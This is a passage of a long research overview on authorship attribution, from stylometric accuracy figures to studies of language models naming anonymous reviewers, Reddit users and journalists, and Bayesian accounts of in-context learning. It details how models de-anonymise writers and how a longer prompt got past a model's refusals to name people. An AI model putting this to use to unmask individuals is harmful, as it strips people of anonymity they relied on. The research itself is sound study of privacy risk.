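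The students' fragments were hard to attribute partly because there were only about 1,260 words of reference text per student, far below the 10,000 words per author that Burrows considered a reliable minimum. Luyckx and Daelemans also cite a study which found that the amount of reference text affected accuracy more than the length of the disputed text did. In Twitter experiments with 50 candidate authors, a neural network attributed a single tweet correctly 54% of the time when it had 50 reference tweets per author and 76% of the time when it had 1,000.

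Richer descriptions of style need even more reference text. In *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014) recorded how often one function word follows another within a few words in the same sentence, for every ordered pair, and compared these patterns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fifty function words give 2,500 ordered pairs to estimate, and any profile of modest length will lack some of them. If a pair occurs in the disputed text but never in a candidate's profile, the divergence is infinite, so one chance absence rules the candidate out. The researchers avoided this by skipping such pairs.

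Segarra and colleagues tuned the method using profiles of 100,000 words per author and texts of 10,000 words. In a later comparison involving ten authors, the networks had an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 10.8% for methods based on word frequencies alone.

### Changes of topic and genre

All these figures apply only when the disputed text resembles the reference text in topic and genre. Otherwise accuracy falls, sometimes drastically. *Authorship identification under domain shift* gathers many such comparisons. In one, 21 American undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. Accuracy was 94% when researchers trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and 82% when they did the same with genres.

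A harsher experiment used fan fiction, keeping the same authors but changing the fictional worlds they wrote about between training and testing. A classifier using three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%, so it had mostly learned to recognise the worlds. Conversation topics can mislead a classifier in the same way. One model of Reddit users scored same-author pairs above different-author pairs 79% of the time, but only 58% of the time when the different authors came from the same conversation. Chance would be 50%.

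*Who could be behind QAnon?* (Cafiero and Camps, 2023) tried to identify the author of the QAnon posts by comparing them to writing by 13 suspects, in overlapping windows of 1,000 words. Accuracy on texts by known authors was over 97%, far better than Delta achieved on novels at that length. Some of the most useful features were stylistic, but others were closer to subject matter. For example, one suspect's profile depended partly on letters from the username of a politician they often mentioned.

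The result for the earliest posts also depended on the choice of reference text. One suspect was by far the best match when Cafiero and Camps included that person's book, but the match disappeared when they left it out. Without the book, the suspect's profile consisted mostly of swear words and insults from private messages. Cafiero and Camps consider the version with the book more reliable for this suspect, but acknowledge that someone not on the list of suspects may have written the posts.

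### Why 25 words can be enough for verification

Recent work on verification seems to contradict Eder. Verification means deciding whether two texts share an author, rather than naming the author as in attribution. *GerAV* (2026) is a verification benchmark built from German Reddit and Twitter posts, with pairs from the same forum and from different forums. *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports F1 scores that rise from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1.0 at 900. F1 combines the share of "same author" answers that are right with the share of same-author pairs that the method finds.

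However, 0.78 is a modest score. If half of the pairs share an author, always answering "same author" gives an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a verifier is right 78% of the time on both same-author and different-author pairs. A "same author" answer then multiplies the odds by 78/22, or about 3.5. That raises a probability of 50% to 78%, but if the candidate is one of 33 equally likely novelists, as in Eder's second study, it raises the probability only from 3% to 10%. With 10,000 candidates, the probability would still be below 0.04%.

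Results on the older student essays confirm that verification is hard when matches are rare. Luyckx and Daelemans tried to decide whether a given student had written a fragment when only one fragment in 145 was by that student. With their best set of features, they found about a quarter of the student's fragments, and only about a quarter of the fragments they attributed to the student were actually by that student.

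The two results also differ in method and in what they measure. The German systems include language models fine-tuned for verification, which can use the whole text, while Delta used the frequencies of 200 words. Eder's threshold is the length beyond which accuracy stops improving, whereas 0.78 is the score at one short length. The results are compatible, because 25 words can be enough to shift the odds slightly even if a crude method needs 5,000 to perform at its best.

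*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures both attribution and verification on the same documents. It contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. It tests attribution through retrieval, in which a model ranks 21,808 candidate documents by their similarity to a given one. The score is the share of cases in which another document by the same author is among the top five. For verification it uses the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. None of the models was trained on the benchmark.

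| Document length (tokens) | Best retrieval score | Llama-3.1-8B base model, retrieval | Best equal error rate, verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 22.0% | 20.2% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 | 54.3% | 54.3% | 4.8% |

Even for the longest documents, an error rate of 4.8% would mean about 1,000 false matches among the 21,808 candidates, so a model can make few errors in verification and still fail at retrieval almost half of the time. The verification figures also overstate how well the models distinguish authors, because given the benchmark's mix of languages, about 87% of randomly chosen pairs are in two different languages, which any model should easily tell apart.

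The base model was the best of the 50 systems tested on documents of more than 100 tokens, although nobody had trained it to compare authors. The researchers averaged its final internal activations over each document and compared the averages. Some of its success probably comes from recognizing topic rather than style. The best retrieval score was 83.8% for research papers, whose authors tend to stay within one field, and only 8.8% for reviews of films and other media. Huang and colleagues also caution that length, genre and language overlap in their data, so the differences between length bands are not due to length alone.

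### One author, several styles

Stylometrists often describe style as a fingerprint that identifies a person and stays the same wherever it appears, and there is some evidence for stable habits. Six White House press secretaries, who all did the same job in the same kind of language, remained recognisable over a year or two. But linguists disagree about what such results measure. Jack Grieve argues that methods based on word frequencies pick up slightly different registers (varieties of language suited to a situation). He gives the example of two columnists on the same newspaper whose function words differed because one tended to tell stories while the other tended to explain.

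In the largest study of the question, *Consistent yet Contextual* (November 2026), Yadav, Jiang and colleagues studied 40,000 authors, 10,000 each from Reddit, books, mailing lists and Wikipedia. The researchers used existing style models to convert each document into a list of numbers describing its style. They then described each author's documents as one to seven clusters, choosing the number that best predicted other documents by that author. One cluster was best for only 21% of authors, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%. Allowing several clusters also made attribution more accurate with every style model they tried.

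How recognisable people were depended on where and when they wrote. Reddit users who posted in only a few communities were easy to identify, with an average probability of about 0.85 for the true author, while those who posted in many were much harder to identify. Novelists were most recognisable just before the middle of a book and least at the beginning and end, where conventions may leave them less freedom. Recognition also fell sharply when the reference texts were up to two years older than the text being attributed. Authors' existing styles shifted over time, but they did not become less consistent or gain extra styles.

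In 956 pairs of emails, people did not move towards the style of the person they were answering, and their replies were slightly easier to identify than their other posts.

Some of the clusters may reflect topics or communities. Yadav and colleagues used style models designed to ignore topic, and their method still worked on Reddit communities held out of training, though less accurately. The second style they attribute to an author may sometimes be just the way everyone writes in a particular forum. This matters less for attribution than it seems, because a profile that leaves out how someone writes in that forum will fit their posts there badly, whether the style is their own or the forum's.

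If an author a has several styles s, the probability that a would write a given text is itself a mixture:

P(text | a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(text | a, s)

Identifying a writer who uses several styles takes little extra text if the reasoner knows all the styles. If someone divides their writing evenly between five styles, the evidence needed to identify them grows by at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats, by the same two-line proof that limits the loss from not knowing the writer. At 0.05 nats per token, that is about 32 extra tokens.

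Attribution is much harder when the text is in a style not previously seen from its author, because then no candidate's known writing resembles it closely. *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports an extreme case involving nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers could tell them apart within either form, but when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones, they did little better than chance. A base model trained on someone's novels but none of their emails may have a milder version of this problem, and a longer email will not necessarily solve it.

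## How much text do language models need to name an author?

A stylometrist starts with a list of candidates and samples of their writing. A language model asked "who wrote this?" starts with neither, so it has to connect the style to a name using what it learned in training about how people write. Its candidates are, in effect, everyone whose writing it has learned something about.

### A test on GPT-4-base

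The most direct measurement on a base model is an informal one that janus posted in a LessWrong discussion. janus gave GPT-4-base, which is GPT-4 without post-training, two comments from the same thread, one at a time. One was by the pseudonymous writer gwern and the other by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. After each comment, janus added a new line reading "- comment by" and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token.

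After gwern's comment, the model assigned about 92% of the probability to tokens that begin "gwern" or "Gwern". After Barnes's comment, it assigned about 6% to "Beth", slightly less than to "adam", "ev" and "Daniel". The prompt did not mention LessWrong, but the names with substantial probability belonged to people who comment there, so the model had narrowed the author down to the forum's commenters even when it could not identify the individual.

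A name can get a high probability simply because it is common, so janus used each comment as a baseline for the other. The probability of "Beth" was about 0.005% after gwern's comment (a log-probability of −9.8) and about 6% after Barnes's own comment (−2.8). Barnes's comment made the name about 1,100 times as likely, a gain of 7.0 nats, but Barnes still did not rank first.

Using gwern's comment from the same thread as a baseline removes much of the topic signal. If the forum or the thread's subject makes "Beth" a more likely name, it does so for both comments and the effect mostly cancels out, though two people in one thread can still write about different parts of the subject. For gwern's comment, 92% of the probability was on gwern, which left only 8% for all other names and lowered "Beth" regardless of what the comment implied about Barnes. Leaving gwern out of the candidates in both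 cases reduces the gain to about 4.5 nats.

The gain for gwern was 3.6 nats by the same measure. It looks smaller than the gain for Barnes partly because a probability can't rise above 1. In log-odds, gwern's gain is about 5.4 nats.

janus repeated the test with davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff. Each comment still raised the probability of its own author's name, but by only about 1.4 nats. Even after gwern's own comment, the first token of "gwern" got just 1.3%. janus concluded that the ability improves drastically with scale.

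Two comments can't establish much. Both writers were well known on the forum, and gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments there. janus didn't give the comments' lengths, so the gains can't be converted into nats per token.

### One text and no candidates

Much larger tests now exist, but they use post-trained models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models one text at a time and asked for the author's name, the reasons and a confidence level. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Unlike GPT-4-base in janus's test, they could reason before answering.

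A model might do well on such a test because it has already seen the text with its author's name attached. The researchers therefore used only texts that had never been public or that appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed bylines, biographies and other direct clues.

The study's largest collection holds 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and did this part alone so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. Six people, including four of the researchers, contributed another 398 private reviews. The recent texts are 1,559 peer reviews from journals that publish them, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit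 comments of at least 200 words.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
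| Published reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

By Fano's inequality, identifying a review's author with 55% accuracy among 3,342 equally likely reviewers requires an average of at least 3.8 nats of information per review. That is more than twice the 1.68-nat minimum for 60% accuracy among 50 candidates, which per-author GPT-2 models achieved on short blog texts.

Naming any co-author of a paper counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the researchers allowed small differences in how a name was written, and requiring an exact match lowers Fable's score from 55.4% to 50.1%. The low scores on published reviews are largely due to reviewers who used AI. An AI-text detector flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews as machine-written, and Fable named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. For reviews in the *Nature* family of journals, again excluding machine-written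 ones, Fable named the reviewer 78% of the time.

The scores also give more weight to people who write a lot, because they count texts rather than authors. Fable correctly named who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, but it named only 26% of the 860 users even once.

When most possible writers are unfamiliar to the model, a correct answer is useful only if something distinguishes it from a wrong one. An ideal reasoner with an incomplete list of candidates becomes certain of whichever candidate fits best. Fable avoided this false certainty fairly well. On the recent texts, it gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's model was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

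Asking several times helps too, as Eder found for stylometric methods. The researchers gave Fable the Reddit comments five times. Its total score hardly changed, ranging from 29.9% to 31.1%, but its answers for individual comments often did. It was right all five times for 25% of comments and wrong all five times for 63%, usually with different wrong guesses. It gave the same answer every time for 404 comments, and was right on 310 of them (77%).

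### What the length results show

All the models did better on longer texts. The pattern is clearest in the stories, which range from 181 to 20,947 words. Fable named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words (13.8%) and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words (43.3%), though these counts are small.

They also compare different stories by different people. An excerpt from an established novelist's new book may well be longer than a newcomer's story in an online magazine, in which case part of the difference in accuracy is due to the author rather than the length. Eder avoided this problem by taking samples of many lengths from the same novels. Desai and colleagues did not test shortened versions of the same texts, so their study can't show the minimum length needed or how quickly accuracy rises with length.

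The private reviews have a similar limitation. Fable named the writer of 68% of the 266 ordinary reviews but only 31% of the 132 meta-reviews, which are much shorter. A meta-review also sums up what several reviewers wrote, which may make its author as hard to identify as its short length does. In addition, only two of the six contributors wrote meta-reviews.

Still, the texts the models could attribute were often far shorter than the 5,000 words Delta needed on English novels. The Reddit comments could be as short as 200 words, and Fable was right most of the time for some groups of users.

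### Why familiarity matters more

The groups that did best were the most active users. Desai and colleagues counted how often each user had posted in the same Reddit community over a year that ended in May 2026, months before the comments in the test:

| Posts and comments in the year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
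| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

For the stories, the researchers used the author's number of ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Fable named the author for 4% of stories by writers without a Goodreads profile, 50% of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by writers with more than 10,000. In the same collection, its accuracy was only three times as high on the longest stories as on the shortest.

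Nobody outside the companies can check how much of a person's writing is in these models' training data, so the researchers instead gave a model only the person's name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. Opus named the writer for 40 of the 71 stories by people it rated at least 1.5, but for only one of the other 135 stories.

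The rating was better than posting activity at predicting which Reddit accounts Opus could identify. Given one account that Opus identified and one that it did not, the identified account had the higher rating 89% of the time and the higher activity 78% of the time. One model's rating also predicted whether another model could name an author. Opus named 35% of the published reviewers whom Gemini rated as known and 4.5% of the others. This suggests the rating reflects how much writing by or about a person is available to train on, not just a peculiarity of one model.

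However, a low rating doesn't guarantee that a model will fail to name someone. More than half of the Reddit comments that Gemini attributed correctly came from accounts it had rated below 1.5.

In Bayesian terms, more exposure could help in two ways. It raises the prior probability that the person wrote a given text, because prolific writers produce more of the text that exists, though even a tenfold higher prior reduces the text needed by only a few dozen tokens. It also gives the model a better estimate of how the person writes, so each token provides more evidence. The study can't separate the two effects. But a longer text can't help a model name someone it has learned nothing about, because the model doesn't know the person's style or name.

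AI systems are an extreme case of familiar writers, since so much of their output is online. In a separate test, the researchers asked models which company's AI had written a text. Fable was right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including all 29 with fewer than 500 words. It was much worse at naming the exact model, and its accuracy depended on how long that model had been public. Fable named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead.

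That test also shows what can happen when the true writer is missing from the candidates. Fable recognised most texts from two versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but attributed nearly all texts from the next version, K3, to Claude. US government agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output. If so, K3's style is close to Claude's, and Fable chose the most similar writer it knew.

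More reasoning can partly make up for weak familiarity. The researchers compared Fable's accuracy at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on 442 Reddit comments. Accuracy stayed at 88% to 89% for accounts Fable rated very familiar, but rose from 70% to 85% for those it rated moderately familiar, from 8% to 38% for those it rated a little familiar, and from 0% to 8% for unfamiliar accounts. Only 19 accounts were rated a little familiar.

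The comments were the same at every effort setting, so the additional correct answers came from evidence in the text that the model hadn't used at lower effort. The amount of text a model needs therefore depends on how long it may think. A base model predicting the next token doesn't first write out pages of reasoning about the author, so the scores at low effort are probably a better guide to what a model can infer as it reads.

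### Topic and style

A model could name an author without recognising anything about how they write. If a review discusses an obscure theorem that three people study, guessing one of the three will often be right. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that the AI-text detector classified as human-written. They gave Opus different amounts of each paper and accepted the name of any co-author:

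- From five keywords describing the topic, Opus named an author of 12% of the papers.
- From the title and abstract, it named an author of 53%.
- From the full text, it named an author of 76%.

In the first two conditions, the experimenters asked Opus to name one junior and one senior researcher who work on the problem, and told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. In the third, they asked for the most likely junior and senior author. Little of the success comes from the broad topic, and a lot comes from the more specific content in an abstract. The further rise to 76%, which is eight more correct answers out of 34 papers, can't all be due to style, because the full text also contains methods, arguments and citations.

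Reviews give a clearer contrast, because a reviewer writes about someone else's work. Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time when given the full review. Knowing the paper's subject therefore barely helps to name the reviewer, although the review itself can still reveal what the reviewer specialises in.

Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by asking authors to cite the reviewers' own papers. Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation, and they accounted for about a quarter of Fable's correct answers. The difference between 80% and 17% overstates the effect of the citations, because most of the machine-written reviews had none. With the machine-written reviews removed, Gemini named 76% of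 the reviewers who cited themselves and 25% of those who did not.

Paraphrasing offers a way to change the style while keeping the content. The researchers had Gemini rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style less identifiable and preserve the meaning. They then asked Opus to name the author of both versions:

| Texts | Original | After rewriting | Share of correct answers lost |
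|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Wording seems to matter most for private reviews and least for papers, where the content is usually enough. Paraphrased stories can still be recognizable because they keep their plot, characters and themes, and many of the authors Opus could name were famous. For 34 stories by authors it rated very familiar, Opus named the right author for 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

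The table doesn't cleanly separate style from content. A paraphrase may keep some of the author's habits, such as the order of their points, and may lose some of the content. Rewriting also adds the rewriter's own style, which could mislead a model even if traces of the author remain.

The researchers ran none of these checks on the ICML reviews, because that would have required new ethical approval. The 55% result is therefore strong evidence that Fable can name reviewers from texts it has never seen, but weaker evidence that it recognizes them by their style.

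The models' explanations mention both content and style. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier. According to Fable's explanation, that position narrowed the field to a few specialists, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax eliminated most of them. Fable named the right person with 27% confidence. Across the ICML reviews, its answers were more often right when the explanation cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more often wrong when the explanation discussed the review's format.

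Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. Web searches supported 96% of the factual claims that could be assessed in explanations from four other models, but a model may still have added a true claim about a researcher after choosing the name.

### Being named from 125 words

Some writers have run the same kind of test on themselves. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known writers. To rule out that Claude was seeing her account details, she had a friend repeat the test on another computer, then ran it again through Anthropic's API. Claude named her both times.

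She had privately run this test on new models for some time, using 1,000-word passages. In a post quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she recalled that earlier models had usually given wrong but flattering answers.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. Adapting Llama-2-7B to a single author gains an average of 0.073 nats per token, which adds up to 12.2 nats over a 125-word passage (about 167 tokens). That would bring a writer with a prior of about 1 in 200,000 to even odds, and a writer who has published as much as Piper surely starts with a higher prior than that for the opening of a political column.

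Claude also named her from writing further from her published work, including a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel. For journalist Megan McArdle, Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel, but fewer words of the eulogy she gave for her mother, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

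In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) repeated Piper's experiment after clearing the account's custom instructions and changing the account name to "Unknown Visitor". Claude said it knew nothing about the user, but it reliably named Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality, from their writing.

Others had less success outside their usual subjects. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Werdmüller reports that Claude identified the author from a few paragraphs of an essay on the open social web, a subject Werdmüller often writes about, but not from a piece of Werdmüller's short fiction. To explain how it identified the essay's author, Claude mostly listed topics and facts about Werdmüller's career, with a few remarks on tone at the end.

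When Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, Claude failed to identify them, but some of its wrong guesses were close friends of the true writer. Given messages from one Discord channel, it named two other members, including Piper. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their social circle. A reader of the article suggested that Claude might have learned that Piper often asks models to guess authors, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks.

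Another reader at first got wrong answers from Claude, which kept choosing names from a long list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. The passage hadn't changed, so the list had presumably acted as a prior, raising the probability of every name on it.

These are anecdotes. People are more likely to publish a test when the result is striking, and nobody knows how many others tried it without success. The word counts are also weak evidence of the minimum a model needs, since they come from a few passages that each writer chose.

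### Do base models name authors more readily?

Some people who experiment with base models believe these models are better than chat models at naming authors. The blogger dynomight gave an unpublished post to ten chat models and asked who wrote it. Only Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus answered correctly, and five of the others guessed the popular blogger Scott Alexander. Someone else then gave the post to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, followed by the word "Author:". The model answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", and gave similar answers a couple more times.

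The strange spelling weakens the comparison, because dynomight's website used to have a subscription form that spelled the name the same way. The base model may have been continuing the post as a web page, ending with the form and the name in it. It would still have had to link the post to the site, but that is easier than naming an author in answer to a question.

One commenter objected that dynomight had asked each model only once. A second attempt, with the hint that the author was not Scott Alexander, did not improve the results. The comparison also did not include a chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the difference could be due to the model's size or training data rather than post-training.

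janus's two comments give a mixed picture. Several people found that chat versions of GPT-4 could also name gwern, sometimes every time they asked. For Barnes's comment, chat models mostly guessed more famous people in AI. This fits with dynomight's five guesses of Scott Alexander, and suggests that post-training may push models towards a few well-known names, so that less famous authors lose out.

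The two kinds of test also measure different things. janus read the probability of the right name directly, so the 6% for "Beth" counts as a partial success. Someone who asks a chat model for its best guess sees only the top answer, so would count the same result as a failure.

A chat model may also decline to answer when it could have named the author. Desai and colleagues gave Fable the same 500 Reddit comments in several ways. With a short question, sent through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, it named a user for 34 comments and was right for 22. It declined most of the rest, usually citing the risk of accusing the wrong person. With the longer prompt from the main study, sent directly through the API, it named a user for 480 comments and was right for 181. That is about eight times as many correct names, so a chat model's failure to name someone is poor evidence that it can't.

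A fair test would compare a base model with its own post-trained version on texts published after both finished training. It would cover many authors, both famous and obscure, and score the probability each version gives to the full correct name, using another text from the same discussion as a baseline. It should also try to get past the chat model's assistant habits. dynomight suggests telling the model to repeat the text exactly and then continue it, which had improved chat models' chess. If the chat model names as many authors under that instruction as the base model does, post-training has only hidden the ability to name them.

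The same experiment could show how quickly the evidence for one writer builds up in one text. Researchers could cut each text off after 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens and record the probability of the author's name each time. Neither janus nor Desai and colleagues did this.

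## Does a language model infer the writer as Bayes' rule says?

The token counts in the worked examples assume a reasoner that weighs evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. People who say that a trained network does this may be making any of three claims:

- The outputs match: the network's next-token probabilities are close to those of the mixture formula.
- The network represents a posterior: its internal activations contain the probabilities of the candidate sources, or equivalent information.
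- The network computes by Bayes' rule: it reaches its predictions by combining priors with likelihoods.

The first claim can be true without the third. Suppose all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, and 7 of 10 flips come up heads. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, that the next flip is heads. A program that counts heads and returns (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) always gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, but it has no list of biases and never multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

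### One hidden concept per document

Xie and colleagues base their account of in-context learning on a model of how documents are generated. Each document has a single concept, drawn at random, that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one. In a Wikipedia biography, for instance, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation.

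A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the tokens, and a prompt made of examples can make use of this inference. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". But biographies don't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is unlikely text even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the model will still infer the right concept.

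Each new example has two effects on the posterior. The tokens inside it favour the right concept on average. The join between examples, where one stops and an unrelated one starts, may favour a wrong concept. The theorem requires the first effect to be larger, which is called the distinguishability condition:

Σ KLⱼ(θ\* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

Here θ\* is the right concept and θ is a wrong one. The left side is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their predictions over the k tokens of one example. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence a join can contribute. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the odds against each one grow exponentially with the number of examples. In the limit, the model's most likely answer is also the best possible one.

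To use invented figures, suppose that each join between examples can add up to 2 nats of misleading evidence and that each token inside an example provides 0.1 nats of useful evidence. Examples of 10 tokens then provide only 1 nat each. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, however many examples the prompt contains, because each one brings another join. Examples of 30 tokens provide 3 nats each, which satisfies the condition. Two concepts that are too alike to satisfy it also make similar predictions, and Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error shrinks roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of tokens in each example.

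The theorem assumes that the network has learned the training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the prompt's concept. It also doesn't give the number of examples needed.

### Tests on artificial data

To test the theory on real networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a set of 1,000 artificial documents containing about 10 million tokens in total. Five hidden Markov models, used equally often, generated the documents. The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

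Further tests showed that in-context learning required the mixture of concepts. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not help. In-context learning also failed when the training documents had random transitions, so that the model saw every pair of tokens but no concepts. And it failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data.

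Other results are less consistent with ideal Bayesian inference. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM answered 96% of the longest prompts correctly and a 16-layer transformer 85%, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary documents like those in the training data. A network that predicts such documents better therefore doesn't necessarily infer the concept better from an unusual prompt. In another test, reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

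### When the hidden concept is a writer

A text by a single writer is in one way an easier case than these prompts because it has no artificial joins, unless it was pasted together from separate pieces such as forum comments. For pasted comments, the theorem suggests that a few long ones are a safer basis for inferring the writer than many short ones of the same total length.

The theorem covers only the most likely next token, which is a serious limitation for imitation. The person in the earlier example puts a comma after 10% of words, while everyone else does so after 5%. A comma is rarely the most likely next token in either case, so a model could fail to reproduce the habit and still meet the theorem's standard. To write like this person, the model would have to match the whole distribution of next tokens.

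Writers also don't stay fixed the way a GINC concept does. Most of the writers Yadav and colleagues studied had several styles, and a novel or forum thread contains several voices.

The failure on unseen concepts is more worrying, since a model won't have been trained on the writing of most people who prompt it. But GINC had only five concepts, so a network trained on it had little to recombine. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining parts it learned separately, such as familiar syntax with unfamiliar content. A new writer's text is mostly a new combination of common habits, so a base model may do much better with new writers than the GINC result implies.

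### Why mixed sources lead to in-context learning

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument that doesn't use hidden Markov models. Training loss is a sum over positions in the text, and the loss at each position can't fall below the uncertainty that remains about the next token once the earlier tokens are known. A perfectly trained network reaches this minimum at every position. When the statistics of the data are the same at every position, the remaining uncertainty never increases as the context grows and usually decreases, so a perfectly trained network of any architecture usually predicts better with more context.

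The effect lasts longest when each document comes from one of several sources. In one of the toy datasets, "Dursley" always follows "Mr." in half of the documents and "Wonka" always does in the other half, with filler words in between. An ideal predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first name in a document and zero on every later name. Transformers trained on this data learned to predict the names in the same way.

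Sources that share a vocabulary take longer to tell apart. Suppose each document records flips of one coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. If the coin is fair and the first flip is heads, an ideal reasoner raises its prediction for a second head from 0.50 to 0.58. Its expected loss rises from 0.693 nats on the first flip to 0.707 on the second. The first flip makes the prediction worse, and later flips correct it. Riechers and colleagues predicted this temporary rise and found it in trained transformers. Similarly, a writer with average habits could seem eccentric for the first few words.

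With many coins of finely spaced biases, the average extra loss on the next flip from not knowing the coin approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips, so doubling the context halves it. The total extra loss keeps growing, roughly as ½ ln ℓ. It can do so and stay under the cap of ln(1/P(w)) because the cap rises as the prior for each bias gets smaller. If writers vary continuously, a model can keep learning about a writer for as long as the text continues, but it gains less and less.

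Riechers and colleagues expect a model given real text to infer the language, genre, author and attitude at increasingly fine levels. They also point out that the loss on one source depends on all the others in the training data. The amount of text a model needs to recognise a writer therefore depends partly on which other writers it was trained on.

The first of the three claims follows almost automatically from this argument when the text resembles the training data. But real networks are imperfect and often process unfamiliar text, so the experiments that follow matter more than the argument.

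### Which prior does the network use?

Even an exact Bayesian predictor needs a prior. Two natural choices are a prior over only the sources in the training data and a prior over the whole range of sources that could have been there. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call a predictor with the first prior "memorising" and one with the second "generalising".

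Suppose that training included just two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and that a new sequence has 6 reds in 10 draws. The memorising predictor gives odds of 16 to 1 for the first urn and a 76% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor, which starts with every proportion of red balls equally likely before any draws, gives 58%. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the two predictions are 80% and 60%. The memorising predictor now assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, although that urn fits the draws badly. The same happens when the true writer isn't among the candidates.

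Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on an urn task, linear regression and a classification task, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few tasks and like the generalising one when there were many. For numbers in between, they often generalised early in training and memorised later.

To explain the switch, the researchers treated training itself as a choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds for memorising are

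γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

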